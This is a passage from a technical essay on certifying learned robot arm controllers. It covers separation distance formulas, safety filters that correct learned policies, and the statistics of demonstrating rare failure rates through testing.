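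These are small amounts of energy. If 10 kg (an invented but plausible figure) of the bin-picking arm moves with the gripper, that mass carries 5 J at 1 m/s. To stay within the two hand limits, the arm would have to slow to about 0.23 m/s and 0.05 m/s respectively. Contact at full speed could cause harm, so the arm has to stop before it reaches anyone.

### How much distance the arm needs

For speed and separation monitoring, the formula for the protective distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* quotes it:

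S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new standards and reports that the formulas are in the normative Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake.

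| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the arm moves before braking starts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking steadily | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Reach into the zone before detection, plus errors in the positions of the person and the robot | Allowance | 0.20 m |
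| S_p | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.09 m |

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment, which uses 2 m/s for a reaching hand. The 0.20 m allowance may be too small for this cell, because a scanner that monitors the floor detects legs, and a person leaning forward can reach well beyond their legs.

None of these terms depends on the learned model. The robot speed in the formula is the limit that the safety controller enforces, so the result holds for any target the model sends. The person's walking accounts for well over half of the distance.

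An engineer can also solve the formula for speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does, to find how fast the arm may approach a person at distance S:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

v_h is the person's speed, T_r is the reaction time, a is the arm's deceleration (3.33 m/s² in the example), and C is the total allowance of 0.20 m. The arm may move at 1 m/s when the person is 1.09 m away, at 0.65 m/s when they are 0.80 m away, and at 0.23 m/s when they are 0.50 m away. It must be stationary by the time they are 0.36 m away.

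These results show a small error in the earlier speed limiter, which lets the arm move at 250 mm/s when the person is exactly 500 mm away, although that speed needs 514 mm with the example's figures. A gradual limit would avoid the sudden step in allowed speed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) increases the speed linearly from zero at the edge of an inner protective field to full speed at the edge of an outer warning field. In this example, a linear limit from 0.36 m to 1.09 m would be safe because the v_max curve lies above it.

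The required distance is only as reliable as the measurements used to calculate it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which a robot's reaction time grows by 60 ms, its braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s² and its sensing uncertainty rises by 0.10 m. The required distance increases by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, and the weaker brakes cause 0.70 m of the increase. For the bin-picking arm, every extra 0.1 s of braking time adds 0.21 m. The factory therefore still has to test the brakes, even if the safety argument doesn't depend on the model.

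### Filters that correct the learned controller

Stopping the arm whenever a limit is near wastes time. A safety filter checks each commanded motion and changes or blocks it if it could become unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive where the arm is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter picks the command closest to the model's choice that satisfies

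dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α, so the arm can approach the boundary only more and more slowly. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds h from the separation rule. It predicts the smallest distance between the person and the robot over the robot's whole stopping motion, assuming that the person's acceleration towards the robot stays constant.

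In November 2025, Römer and colleagues took a different approach for diffusion policies. Their filter computes a smooth path through the policy's next few movements and then changes only the speed along it. Up to 1,000 times a second, it checks the next short stretch of path followed by a complete stop, calculating everywhere the robot and the person could be during that time. If the check succeeds, the arm continues. Otherwise, it carries out the most recent stop that passed the check.

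The filter guarantees that the moving arm never touches a person or, in tasks that allow contact, that it stays below the energy threshold. This guarantee depends on known limits on the person's speed and acceleration, the errors in measuring the person's position, and the arm's deviation from its path. In tests, a real arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a hand, and fed a printed face with a fork. Its success rate averaged 80% with the filter and 79% without it. Without the filter, the arm violated the safety limits 56% of the time.

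The simulation results were less favorable because the filter needs commands expressed as joint angles, and converting to them lowered the success rate. An ordinary controller achieved 91% success on three tasks, compared with 70% after the conversion. Turning the filter on then made little difference, with success rates of 69% to 72%.

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, June 2026) describes a filter that keeps a robot arm from hitting itself and the objects around it. The filter samples joint positions near the current one and tests each for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene. It then cuts away the parts of the space where collisions occur until a statistical test passes. If the model's next movement would take the arm outside the remaining region, the filter shortens the movement but keeps its direction. If the test doesn't pass within 12 rounds, a fallback moves the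 arm towards the middle of the region, away from the obstacles.

The formal guarantee is that, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of the region's volume is in collision. It does not cover individual movements. Beaudin and colleagues derive a collision probability from it by assuming that the model chooses uniformly within the region. They also assume that the simulated scene is accurate and that objects stay still or move only occasionally, and they leave moving people to future work. By their formula, these settings need about 2,100 samples (if the logarithm is natural), but they list 1,024, so it is unclear whether the experiments met the guarantee's required sample size.

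In 200 simulated attempts to pick a can out of clutter, the arm was in collision for 0.02% of time steps according to the text and 0.04% according to the results table, both far below 2%. An attempt lasted 1,057 steps on average, so the arm was in collision for an average of 0.2 to 0.4 steps per attempt. That may be acceptable when the arm can hit only a can or a bin, but it would not be if the arm could hit a person's hand.

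*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, October 2026) presents the third filter. The filter divides the possible positions and velocities of the gripper into a grid of cells. For every cell and every available acceleration, it works out which cells the gripper could reach next, allowing for disturbances. It then works backwards from the goal to find the "winning set", the cells from which the arm can always reach the goal without a collision. At run time, the filter leaves a movement unchanged if it stays in the winning set. Otherwise, it looks up the accelerations that are safe in the current cell and uses the one that best fits the intended path.

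This is the most ambitious guarantee because it includes reaching the goal. It holds if the grid covers everything the arm could do, the disturbances stay within their bounds, the obstacle model matches reality, and the safety margin is wide enough for the tool. If obstacles move, a server must also recompute the winning set fast enough. On the real arm, updates came every 400 ms, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m in that time. If the server finds no solution, the learned controller's uncertified command may go through, whereas a safety controller would have to stop the arm.

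| Test | Success without filter | Success with filter | Unsafe behaviour without filter | Unsafe behaviour with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, real tasks near people | 79% | 80% | 56% of time steps | None observed |
| Beaudin and colleagues, simulated clutter | 73.3% | 66.4% | 31.3% of time steps | 0.02% or 0.04% of time steps |
| Beaudin and colleagues, real arm with a new obstacle | 52% | 44% | Collision in every run | None in 25 runs |
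| Kumar and colleagues, simulated handwriting motions | Not reported | 95.67% | Not reported | No collisions in 300 trials |

Kumar and colleagues compared their filter with a barrier-function filter, which succeeded in 65.67% of trials and had collisions in 18%. They did not compare it with the unfiltered motions, so it is unknown how much their guarantee lowers task success.

### Hazards that a speed limit misses

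A robot arm can hurt someone without touching them. If the gripper opens at a height of 1.5 m while moving horizontally at 1 m/s, the part lands about 0.55 m further on and may bounce. A long part is more dangerous because its far end can move faster than the gripper, by 1 m/s if the part sticks out half a metre and the wrist turns at 2 radians per second. Some tools, such as blades, hot nozzles and lasers, are dangerous at any speed. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) also count damage to objects and surroundings as a safety failure, and they found weak formal support for long tasks that involve a lot of contact.

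A defender of the external view can reply that a safety controller can limit more than speed. It can cut the power to a laser or keep the gripper from opening except above a tray. A spring-loaded gripper keeps its hold when the air supply fails, and a screen can catch anything that still falls. For the distance calculation, *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* includes the tool and any attached parts in the volume the robot might sweep through while stopping.

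This reply works only for hazards that someone has thought of. Hazard analysis therefore matters more than it does for a programmed arm, because a learned controller might use a part in a way that no programmer would, for instance to push other parts aside. The team can rely less on foreseeing each hazard by assuming the worst, for example that the gripper may open at any moment and at the highest permitted speed.

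### When the filter confuses the policy

A learned model is most reliable in situations that resemble its training data, and a filter can move the arm into unfamiliar ones. When Römer and colleagues tried a barrier-function filter on the block-sorting task, it pushed the arm away from the person and into positions absent from the demonstrations, and the model often failed to recover. The success rate was 43%, compared with 80% for the filter that only slows the arm along its path. With X-Safe on a real arm, the fallback and the model sometimes pushed in nearly opposite directions, so the arm repeatedly moved away from the obstacle and back towards it until the run failed.

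These are failures to finish the job, which supporters of the external view accept in exchange for safety. They become dangerous only if the filter's guarantee depends on the model behaving normally, which may be the case for X-Safe because it assumes uniform choices. Good design also reduces these failures. Römer and colleagues gave their model camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs don't look unusual when the filter slows the arm down. Beaudin and colleagues suggest training the model with the filter in place.

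### When stopping is not the safe state

The simplest backup is a stop, but a stop can leave someone in danger. If the gripper has pinned a worker's hand against the bin, stopping the arm in place keeps the hand trapped. A two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) finds that the time such a robot takes to stop depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The stopping time T therefore depends on untrusted software, and engineers can no longer certify the separation distance independently of that software.

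The backup in Simplex can be an action other than stopping. Sha and colleagues included an optional safety controller for machines that don't fail safely by themselves, which can open the gripper, back away or lower a load. The engineer has to choose a safe state for each hazard. A better fallback than a plain stop can also help production. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced X-Safe's fallback with a plain stop, success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

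For an arm bolted to the floor, stopping with the brakes on is safe in most situations. The main exception is when the arm traps someone. A low energy limit where the arm could clamp a hand reduces the harm, and a way to move the arm by hand lets a trapped worker get free. The objection is much stronger with humanoids, for which nobody has an equally simple backup.

### Guards that get in the way of production

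Lost production can lead to injury if it gives people a reason to switch the guard off. On the real arm with the new obstacle, X-Safe increased the average time for a successful run from 53.7 s to 96.6 s. An operator with a quota might well look for a way round such a delay. If someone bypasses the scanner once in 1,000 hours, they disable it a thousand times as often as PL d allows the hardware to fail, and the ceiling on the injury rate no longer holds.

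Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment, so a designer can't just blame the operator. The best remedy is probably to make the guard less annoying. Slowing the arm gradually reduces the number of full stops, and zones that fit how people use the cell reduce it further. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a system that tracks where people stand over time, proposes new zones, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space.

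These measures reduce the temptation, though none of the filter experiments followed operators long enough to show by how much. The objection weakens the claim that safety doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. A model that constantly runs into its limits gives people more reason to remove them, so its quality somewhat affects safety even when the safety controller works perfectly.

### Filters that need learned perception

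A filter that protects people has to know where they are. The method of Römer and colleagues takes the person's position as an input with a bounded error, and X-Safe needs the position and size of every object. If a neural network supplies this information, the safety of the arm again depends on a learned model, and a proof about the filter does not cover a person the network misses. Research systems already use networks in this way. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes one that locates people with deep learning and sets the robot's speed accordingly.

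The usual solution is a sensor that doesn't have to recognise anyone. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in its field, and the safety controller treats a worker, a trolley and a cardboard box alike. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, applying the Simplex pairing to perception so that learned components work alongside a safety layer that engineers can verify.

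With simple sensing, a robot has to keep farther from people and move more slowly near them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that filters with continuous measurements of a person's pose let the robot keep working with someone about 0.2 m away. With the bin-picking arm's scanner and the figures used above, a worker who stands 0.6 m from the arm all day limits its approach speed to 0.38 m/s, and the arm stops if a worker comes within 0.36 m.

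## The view that failure should be measured over a distribution

A camera with a learned person detector could let the arm work closer to people than a laser scanner does, but only if someone knows how often the detector misses a person. Supporters of the statistical view would test a frozen model on randomly drawn situations and compare an upper confidence bound on its failure probability with the level that the standard requires. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that where engineers already quantify risk, it is unreasonable to exempt the software.

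The method needs a great many trials, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone can run enough of them.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that n people enter the robot's zone, independently and with all the variety of real use, and the detector misses none of them. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

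(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% |

The same reasoning works for time. If dangerous failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T.

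A test can continue after a failure. One failure raises the 3 in these formulas to about 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3, as long as the tester fixed the length of the test beforehand and nobody changes the model in response to a failure.

Robotics papers usually report two-sided intervals on the success rate, which answer a slightly different question. Take a policy (the usual name for a model that chooses motions) that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20. The exact 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its lower limit is 0.025^(1/20), or 83.2%. The Wilson interval is an approximation that is easier to compute. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, gives the formula:

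(2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

Here p̂ is the observed success rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When p̂ is 1, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 20/23.84, or 83.9%. The simplest textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would have zero width at 100%, wrongly implying that 20 trials leave no uncertainty. By either of the better methods, a policy that succeeds in all 20 trials could still fail about one time in six.

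### Test hours for PL d

The upper limit of the PL d band is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. To show a rate below that with 95% confidence, a tester needs 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Running continuously, one arm would take 342 years and 1,000 arms would take 125 days. For 10⁻⁷, the lower limit of the band, 1,000 arms would need 1,250 days, or nearly three and a half years. For the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ that ISO 10218 sets for single-channel circuits, they would need about 282 days.

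These hours are enough only if the test has no failures, and a good detector can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chance is 74%. A maker therefore needs either a detector that is much better than the standard demands or a longer test that tolerates a few failures.

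If the detector alone controlled when the arm stopped during testing, its failures could injure the workers nearby. The laser scanner can instead stay in control while the system only records what the detector would have done. However, people may behave differently around an arm that stops early, so the recorded entries may not quite match those the detector would face on its own.

### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

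The standard case against this approach comes from two 1993 papers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), writing at NASA, considered systems such as flight controls, whose required failure probability was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours. A probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

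Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of estimating the failure rate with less testing. The first is to remove each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input had dropped from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

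The other idea was redundancy. Separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a vote, so it fails only if at least two versions fail together. If each version fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹². But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli also showed that testing for independence saves no time, because ruling out rare joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system.

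Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who begins in a particular kind of ignorance, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 125 days without a failure, the fleet of 1,000 arms has an even chance of another 125. The same prior belief gives a 95% upper bound of 3/t₀ on the failure rate, the same as the classical bound. The paper's debugging example shows why extrapolation helps so little. After 40 failures of a command and control system, the time spent on testing was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The large faults had already been fixed, and each new one took longer to find and mattered less.

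They also doubted that a good development process could fill the gap. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance that it fails next time is still 1 in 12.

Less of this applies to a robot arm than people often assume, because the required failure rates are less strict. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of 10⁻⁹ per hour had prompted their paper. PL d is between 100 and 1,000 times less strict. Butler and Finelli classed rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ as "moderate reliability", and their proof of infeasibility concerns anything stricter. Robot makers can also test far more than ten copies. NVIDIA's partners have over two million arms in factories. If 1% of those all ran the same frozen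 model and somebody recorded where the people were, they would accumulate 3 million hours in about six days.

Butler and Finelli pointed out another exception. Testing may demonstrate even 10⁻⁹ in a reasonable time if the system rarely receives an input and each test is quick. They calculated 16 days for a system that gets one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten inputs a second or more. A person detector falls in between. If people enter ten times an hour, testers who stage an entry every ten seconds can test 36 times faster than normal operation would. With 100 test cells, they could run 30 million entries, enough to demonstrate 10⁻⁶ per hour, in about 35 days. But it is hard to stage 30 million entries that vary as much as real ones, and sliding a dummy along the same rail each time doesn't provide that variety.

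The standards reflect both sides of the dispute. Daniels and Tudor report that IEC 61508-3 recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4, while IEC 61508-7 acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. For PL d, the arguments of 1993 show that a demonstration would require a lot of testing, repeated after every retraining, but they do not show that it is impossible.

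### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas assume independent trials, and it is easy to count trials that are not independent. The example model runs 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would correspond to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per inference. Showing that would take 216 billion inferences without a failure, which is the same 3 million hours of operation.

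Frames of the same person are not independent, so counting each frame as a separate trial makes a short test look long. Suppose the camera films 100 people for five seconds each, producing 10,000 frames. The rule of three should be applied to the 100 people, which gives a bound of 3%. Using the frame count instead would give 0.03%.

An error rate per frame also doesn't show how the misses are grouped, which matters for safety. A detector that misses 1% of frames might miss isolated frames at random. The arm then still stops almost on time, because the next frame arrives 50 ms later and a walking person covers only 8 cm in between. Or the detector might miss every frame of one person in a hundred, and the arm hits that person. Counting failures by demand distinguishes these cases.

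Demands can also depend on each other. If 30 workers each enter 100 times, the tester has 3,000 entries but only 30 people, with 30 ways of dressing and moving. Abuelsamen applies the same principle to claims about objects that a robot has never handled, where the sample size is the number of objects. He calculates that a margin of ten percentage points requires 93 objects.

A thousand arms that run one model will all fail on the same inputs. The statistics still hold if each arm meets its own independent sample of situations, but arms in one building share the same windows, dust, uniforms and shift pattern. If the 1,000 arms stand in ten factories, the sample size is ten for any condition that affects a whole site, such as low winter sun through a skylight. Even if no such condition appears in those ten factories, it could still exist in up to 26% of factories, however many million hours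 the arms have run.

*Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (Kshirsagar and Rypkema, 2026) reports tests of policies that had to move a box in simulation. Models that predicted several movements at a time never succeeded in 780 attempts. Pooling these attempts would have put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.5%. The paper instead reports four separate evaluations, each with an upper limit of 1.9%, because attempts by one trained model are not independent evidence about the training method.

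That objection does not apply to a maker who wants to approve one frozen model, but it applies again when the maker wants to approve the next version. Kshirsagar and Rypkema also trained a simpler policy three times on the same data, changing only the initial weights and the order of the examples, and got success rates of 2.6%, 5.1% and 11.8%.

### How laboratories test robot policies

Research experiments fall far short of millions of hours. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands, and only 70 report the number of trials behind a success rate. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition on a real robot, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Succeeding in all 15 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of 18%. Robot hands are harder to control than the gripper on an industrial arm, so the success rates may not carry over, but small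 samples are no more informative for grippers.

Some groups test much more rigorously. According to Abuelsamen, Toyota Research Institute runs each policy 50 times per task and condition on hardware and 200 times in simulation, with evaluators who don't know which policy they are watching. The institute has warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". Abuelsamen proposes about 100 real trials for each reported rate, which gives a margin of error of at most ten percentage points.

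The success rates are also far below what a safety function needs. In *DynamicManip*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies to handle moving objects and tested each one 30 times per task on real arms. Picking objects from a moving belt, the task closest to factory work, succeeded 73.3% of the time (Wilson interval 56% to 86%), and catching a bottle succeeded 83.3%. A policy that learned from 50 human demonstrations scored 70.0% on belt picking, one fewer successful pick. A carefully tuned industrial cell may well do better than these laboratory tests, but even a 99.9% success rate would mean one failure per 1,000 picks on average.

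Most of those failures, such as dropping a bottle, would hurt nobody, while a trial can count as a success even if the arm sweeps past someone's face on its way to the pick. Each trial therefore needs a separate criterion for safety. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Physical AI* about a robot that washes a cup, since successful motions don't establish that the cup is clean.

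A criterion can also be too easy to meet. Kshirsagar and Rypkema used a simulated benchmark in which the robot has to place a box inside a circle. In 5 of the 200 scenarios, the box starts directly above the circle, and the software records a success after 0.3 seconds with both arms still. A policy that did nothing would therefore score 2.5%. They excluded these five scenarios and watched a recording of each remaining success before counting it.

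Safety tests have the same weakness on a larger scale. A detector that always reports an empty zone passes every hour in which nobody enters. Running such a dummy detector through the whole test is an easy way to find out how many of the hours test whether a detector can detect a person.

Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by letting the tester check after each one whether the evidence is sufficient. The method corrects for these repeated checks so that they don't raise the error rate. Abuelsamen reports that a method by Snyder and colleagues, which grades partial progress instead of recording only success or failure, cut hardware trials by about 45%. In one comparison, 18 graded trials were enough to establish a difference between policies, where 80 would otherwise have been needed.

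These savings reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies, but not the number needed to approve a safe one. If a procedure accepts a model after n clean trials, a model whose failure rate is at the limit p passes with probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping the risk of wrongly accepting that model to 5% therefore requires n to be at least about 3/p. A sequential test can only reject a bad model sooner. Grading trials might help more. A tester could record how close the gripper came to the worker and estimate the chance of contact from the near misses, but that requires an assumption about how near misses and contacts are related.

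### Correcting a simulator with real runs

Simulated trials cost very little. Kshirsagar and Rypkema ran 200 in 38 minutes for $3.49. But simulated results can be badly wrong. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 trials of the same task on the real arm.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found a way to use such a simulator without trusting it. They run a small number of trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene, and then add many trials in simulation only. The estimate is

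(average simulated score over all trials) + (average of real minus simulated score over the paired trials)

For example, if the simulator averages 0.70 and the real robot scores 0.05 lower on average in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.65. Badithela and colleagues also compute a confidence interval. It is valid for any sample size if all the scenes are drawn independently from the operating distribution and the ones run on the real robot are chosen at random.

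Tests of the method used a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval for a diffusion policy shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. By the paper's measure of hardware trials saved, getting the same precision from real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. For a larger general-purpose policy, the saving was just over 20%. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the diffusion policy and 0.59 for the larger one. In a third case it was close to zero, and the simulations saved no hardware trials. Beyond a certain point, more simulations didn't help in any of the cases, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real trials.

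That last result has serious consequences for rare failures. Reality can fail where the simulator also fails, or where the simulator shows no problem, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + probability that the simulator passes and reality fails

Only paired trials provide evidence about the final term. If n of them produce no such disagreement, the term's upper bound is 3/n, or about 5% for 60 pairs. Even a billion simulations would not lower this bound. The method works well for average success rates, for which Badithela and colleagues designed it, but it can't replace the 3 million hours without further assumptions.

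### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling addresses a different source of waste, which is that most random trials are uneventful. The tester draws situations from another distribution, Q, that contains more of the dangerous ones, and then gives each failure a weight to undo the distortion:

p ≈ (1/n) × the sum, over all failures x, of D(x)/Q(x)

D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of situation x in real use and in the test, respectively. Crouching people make up 0.1% of entries, and the detector described earlier misses half of them, so it fails 5 times in 10,000 entries. In 1,000 ordinary trials, the tester would expect one crouching person and would quite likely see no failure.

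If half of the test entries are crouching people, each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The tester sees about 250 misses in 1,000 trials, and 250 × 0.002/1,000 gives the correct miss rate of 5 in 10,000. The typical error is about 5%. An ordinary random test would need about 670,000 trials to be as precise.

The gain depends on the tester knowing both that crouching is a problem for the detector and how common it is. If the true share of crouching is 2%, the estimate is too low by a factor of 20. If the detector also misses people who carry a large sheet of cardboard, and Q contains none of them, the estimate leaves them out without any warning sign. According to Badithela and colleagues, developers of self-driving software have used importance sampling in simulation to get statistical confidence in safety, but the real distribution of situations is hard to model, which can bias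 the result.

The technique also works without a simulator. Testers can ask 3,000 people to crouch beside a real arm (with the scanner on), and if the detector misses none of them, its failure probability for crouching people is at most 1 in 1,000. Crouching people make up 1 in 1,000 entries, so they contribute at most 10⁻⁶ to p. But this result covers only 0.1% of entries. For the other 99.9%, which are ordinary entries by upright, well-lit people, a bound of 10⁻⁶ still takes about 3 million trials, because there is nothing unusual to search for.

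### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them use that knowledge. But the result depends on the exact shape of the prior belief, which nobody can really specify. In conservative Bayesian inference, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes it, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as a degree of confidence that the system is reliable enough, which operational testing then refines. The method assumes the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

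For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the detector's dangerous failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 10⁻⁶. In the worst case consistent with this belief, a good detector has a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ and a bad one has a rate just above 10⁻⁶, where it is hardest to identify. After T hours without a failure, the odds that the detector is good have risen by a factor of e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷)T). Raising them from 9:1 to the required 19:1 takes about 830,000 failure-free hours.

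| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ | Clean hours needed | Days for 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 136 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 72 |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 35 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

With a prior belief of 50%, the assessor needs slightly more test hours than the classical method requires, because the assessor assumes the worst. At 95%, the assessor can skip the test. The prior belief then replaces millions of test hours, so it should be well founded.

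Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that strong prior beliefs must have a scientific foundation, and found that combining several kinds of evidence gives no dramatic improvement. For the speed limiter in the safety controller, a code review and a complete specification could provide that foundation. For a neural network, the best available basis is probably the record of earlier models from the same process. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence in the next model requires eight successes out of eight. Each success would require demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which takes 30 million hours.

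The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage when trials are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* includes the dependence between successive runs in the assessment, and a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), concludes that such assessments need not assume independence. Allowing for dependence is a more realistic starting point than the rule of three for arms that share a building.

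### Combining a model with a guard

The most effective way to reduce the test hours is to stop asking one component for the whole 10⁻⁶. Suppose the bin-picking model is supposed to keep the gripper on its own side of the table, and the safety controller brakes the arm if it comes too close to the worker's side. Harm then requires the model to make a mistake and the guard to miss it:

harm rate = (rate at which the model needs the guard) × (probability that the guard misses a demand)

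If the model needs the guard less than once in 100 hours, and the guard misses 1 demand in 10,000, harm occurs less than once in a million hours. Both rates are practical to test. For the model, one arm runs for 300 hours without needing the guard, which takes less than two weeks. For the guard, a test rig sends the arm toward the worker's side 30,000 times, and the guard must stop it every time. After retraining the model, the maker has to repeat only the 300-hour run.

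Each of these claims has 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 10%. For 95% confidence in the product, each claim needs 97.5%, which raises the totals to 369 hours and about 36,900 demands.

The formula leaves out faults that last. If a relay in the guard sticks, the guard will miss the next demand, rather than 1 in 10,000, and a demand comes every 100 hours. The total must therefore include the guard's own dangerous failure rate as well as the product. That rate was 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour in the earlier sum for the scanner, safety controller and drives, so the total is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is outside PL d.

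A maker can fix this in two ways. The first is to require 1,000 clean hours from the model instead of 300, because if the hardware takes up 7 × 10⁻⁷, the product has to stay below 3 × 10⁻⁷. The second is to have an operator test the guard at the start of every eight-hour shift. A fault then lasts four hours on average, with about a 4% chance that a demand arrives in that time, so faults that the test can reveal add only 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

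Independence is harder to achieve. The guard's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has to hold for the demands that the model causes, and these may be the difficult ones. Littlewood and Strigini explained that even separately developed programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose that both the model and the guard rely on cameras, and that the air is dusty 1% of the time. The guard misses 1 demand in 100 in dust and none in clean air, so tests spread evenly over time would show an average of 1 miss in 10,000. If the model also makes all its mistakes in dust, the guard will miss 1 in 100 of the demands that occur in operation, and the harm rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times the calculated rate. Butler and Finelli warned that a test of reasonable length would not reveal this. In one of their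 examples, joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours, and a year of testing would most likely show none.

A guard that reads joint encoders instead of a camera avoids the problem of dust. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the guard and the model is most convincing when the two share as little as possible. Testers can also check the guard by replaying situations where the model failed, although a model good enough for this argument will have few such failures.

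The calculation also works only for a guard that acts when the model makes a mistake. The scanner beside the bin has to act whenever a person walks up, however well the model performs. At ten visits an hour, a scanner that missed 1 visit in 10,000 would leave someone unprotected once in 1,000 hours. A model that needed its guard only once in 100 hours would also be much better than the unfiltered policies that Römer and colleagues tested near people.

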